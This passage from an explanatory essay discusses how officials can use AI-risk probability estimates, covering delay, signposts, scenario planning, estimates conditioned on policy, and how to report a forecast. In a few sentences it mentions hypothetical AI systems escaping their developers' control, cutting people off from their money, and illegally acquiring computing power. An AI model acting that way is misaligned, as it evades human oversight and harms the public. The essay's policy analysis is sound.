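This assumes the measure will work as well later. If delay reduced the share of the risk it could remove from 10% to 2%, the benefit would only equal the cost even at a risk of 10%. Waiting would gain nothing, so officials should act now. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to worry about this kind of delay.

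Forecasting can also help officials decide what to watch for while they wait. McCaslin and colleagues built their trees of questions from interviews, which identified events that would change experts' estimates. A government could announce that it will impose a particular restriction if one of these events occurs, for example if an AI cuts many people off from their money. The public could then check whether the event had happened instead of having to judge a forecaster's intuition, which partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons. They accept using forecasts of AI milestones for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

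### Stories without probabilities

Even an accurate probability may not help people choose what to do. Harford retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning, about strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast how many millions of instructions per second the world would want, but hadn't thought seriously about which machines would run them. They could have been exactly right about the total and still not have foreseen laptops and game consoles. Harford suggests they would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer.

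A government can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% which disaster to prepare for. The figure could refer mainly to terrorists using AI to design a disease or to an AI escaping its developers' control, and these require different preparations. Scenario planners would describe such scenarios in detail and check which measures help in several of them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) recommends constructing these scenarios systematically, because nobody can list all the events involving advanced AI that need probabilities.

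Scenarios have weaknesses too. A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, even though adding detail can't make it more probable. Scenarios alone are also not enough to decide how to divide a limited budget. A government that spends nine times as much on preventing engineered diseases as on controlling AI systems has to defend that choice, and for that it needs at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is and how much the money would help.

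### Estimates that already include the response

Many estimates of AI risk already allow for what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk would be 0.5% with an international treaty on AI and 8% without one, and gives the treaty an 80% chance. The forecaster's overall estimate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%.

An official might read the 2% estimate, decide the risk is too low to justify a treaty, and drop the treaty. The risk would then be 8%. The treaty would have reduced it to 0.5%, but the official can't work out that difference from the 2%.

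Officials need estimates of AI risk for the options in front of them, such as passing a particular law or leaving the rules as they are. They rarely need to know the risk in a world without any safety work. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that has about zero chance of killing us, but only because we are certain to deflect it. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk, since nobody can separate safety work from the rest of AI development. That conclusion goes too far, because estimating the risk under each option doesn't require separating them.

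Even then, the question needs careful wording. A forecaster might assign a higher risk to futures with a strict law because governments tend to pass strict laws after something has gone wrong. Officials should therefore ask what would happen if they passed the law now.

### How to report an estimate

People can interpret the same number very differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people in an AI lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

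They ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind a number, and they praise the 2022 tournament for publishing participants' reasons at length. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only researchers' combined answers.

A useful estimate would also include the event, the deadline, the assumed policies, the range and the forecaster's confidence. For example, an expert could give a 4% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2050. They would explain that this is the average of two equally likely cases, 2% if a proposed safety law passes this year and 6% if it doesn't, and that anything from 0.5% to 15% seems reasonable. They would say that their confidence is low because the estimate is based on tests of current models and a guess about how later ones will behave. They could also give a 20% chance that an AI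 will illegally acquire $100 million of computing power by 2030, and say that their 4% estimate would rise to 8% if this happened and fall to 3% if it didn't. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, an official could use the expert's estimates to calculate that the law is worth up to $4 trillion, and then decide whether the evidence is good enough to rely on those estimates.
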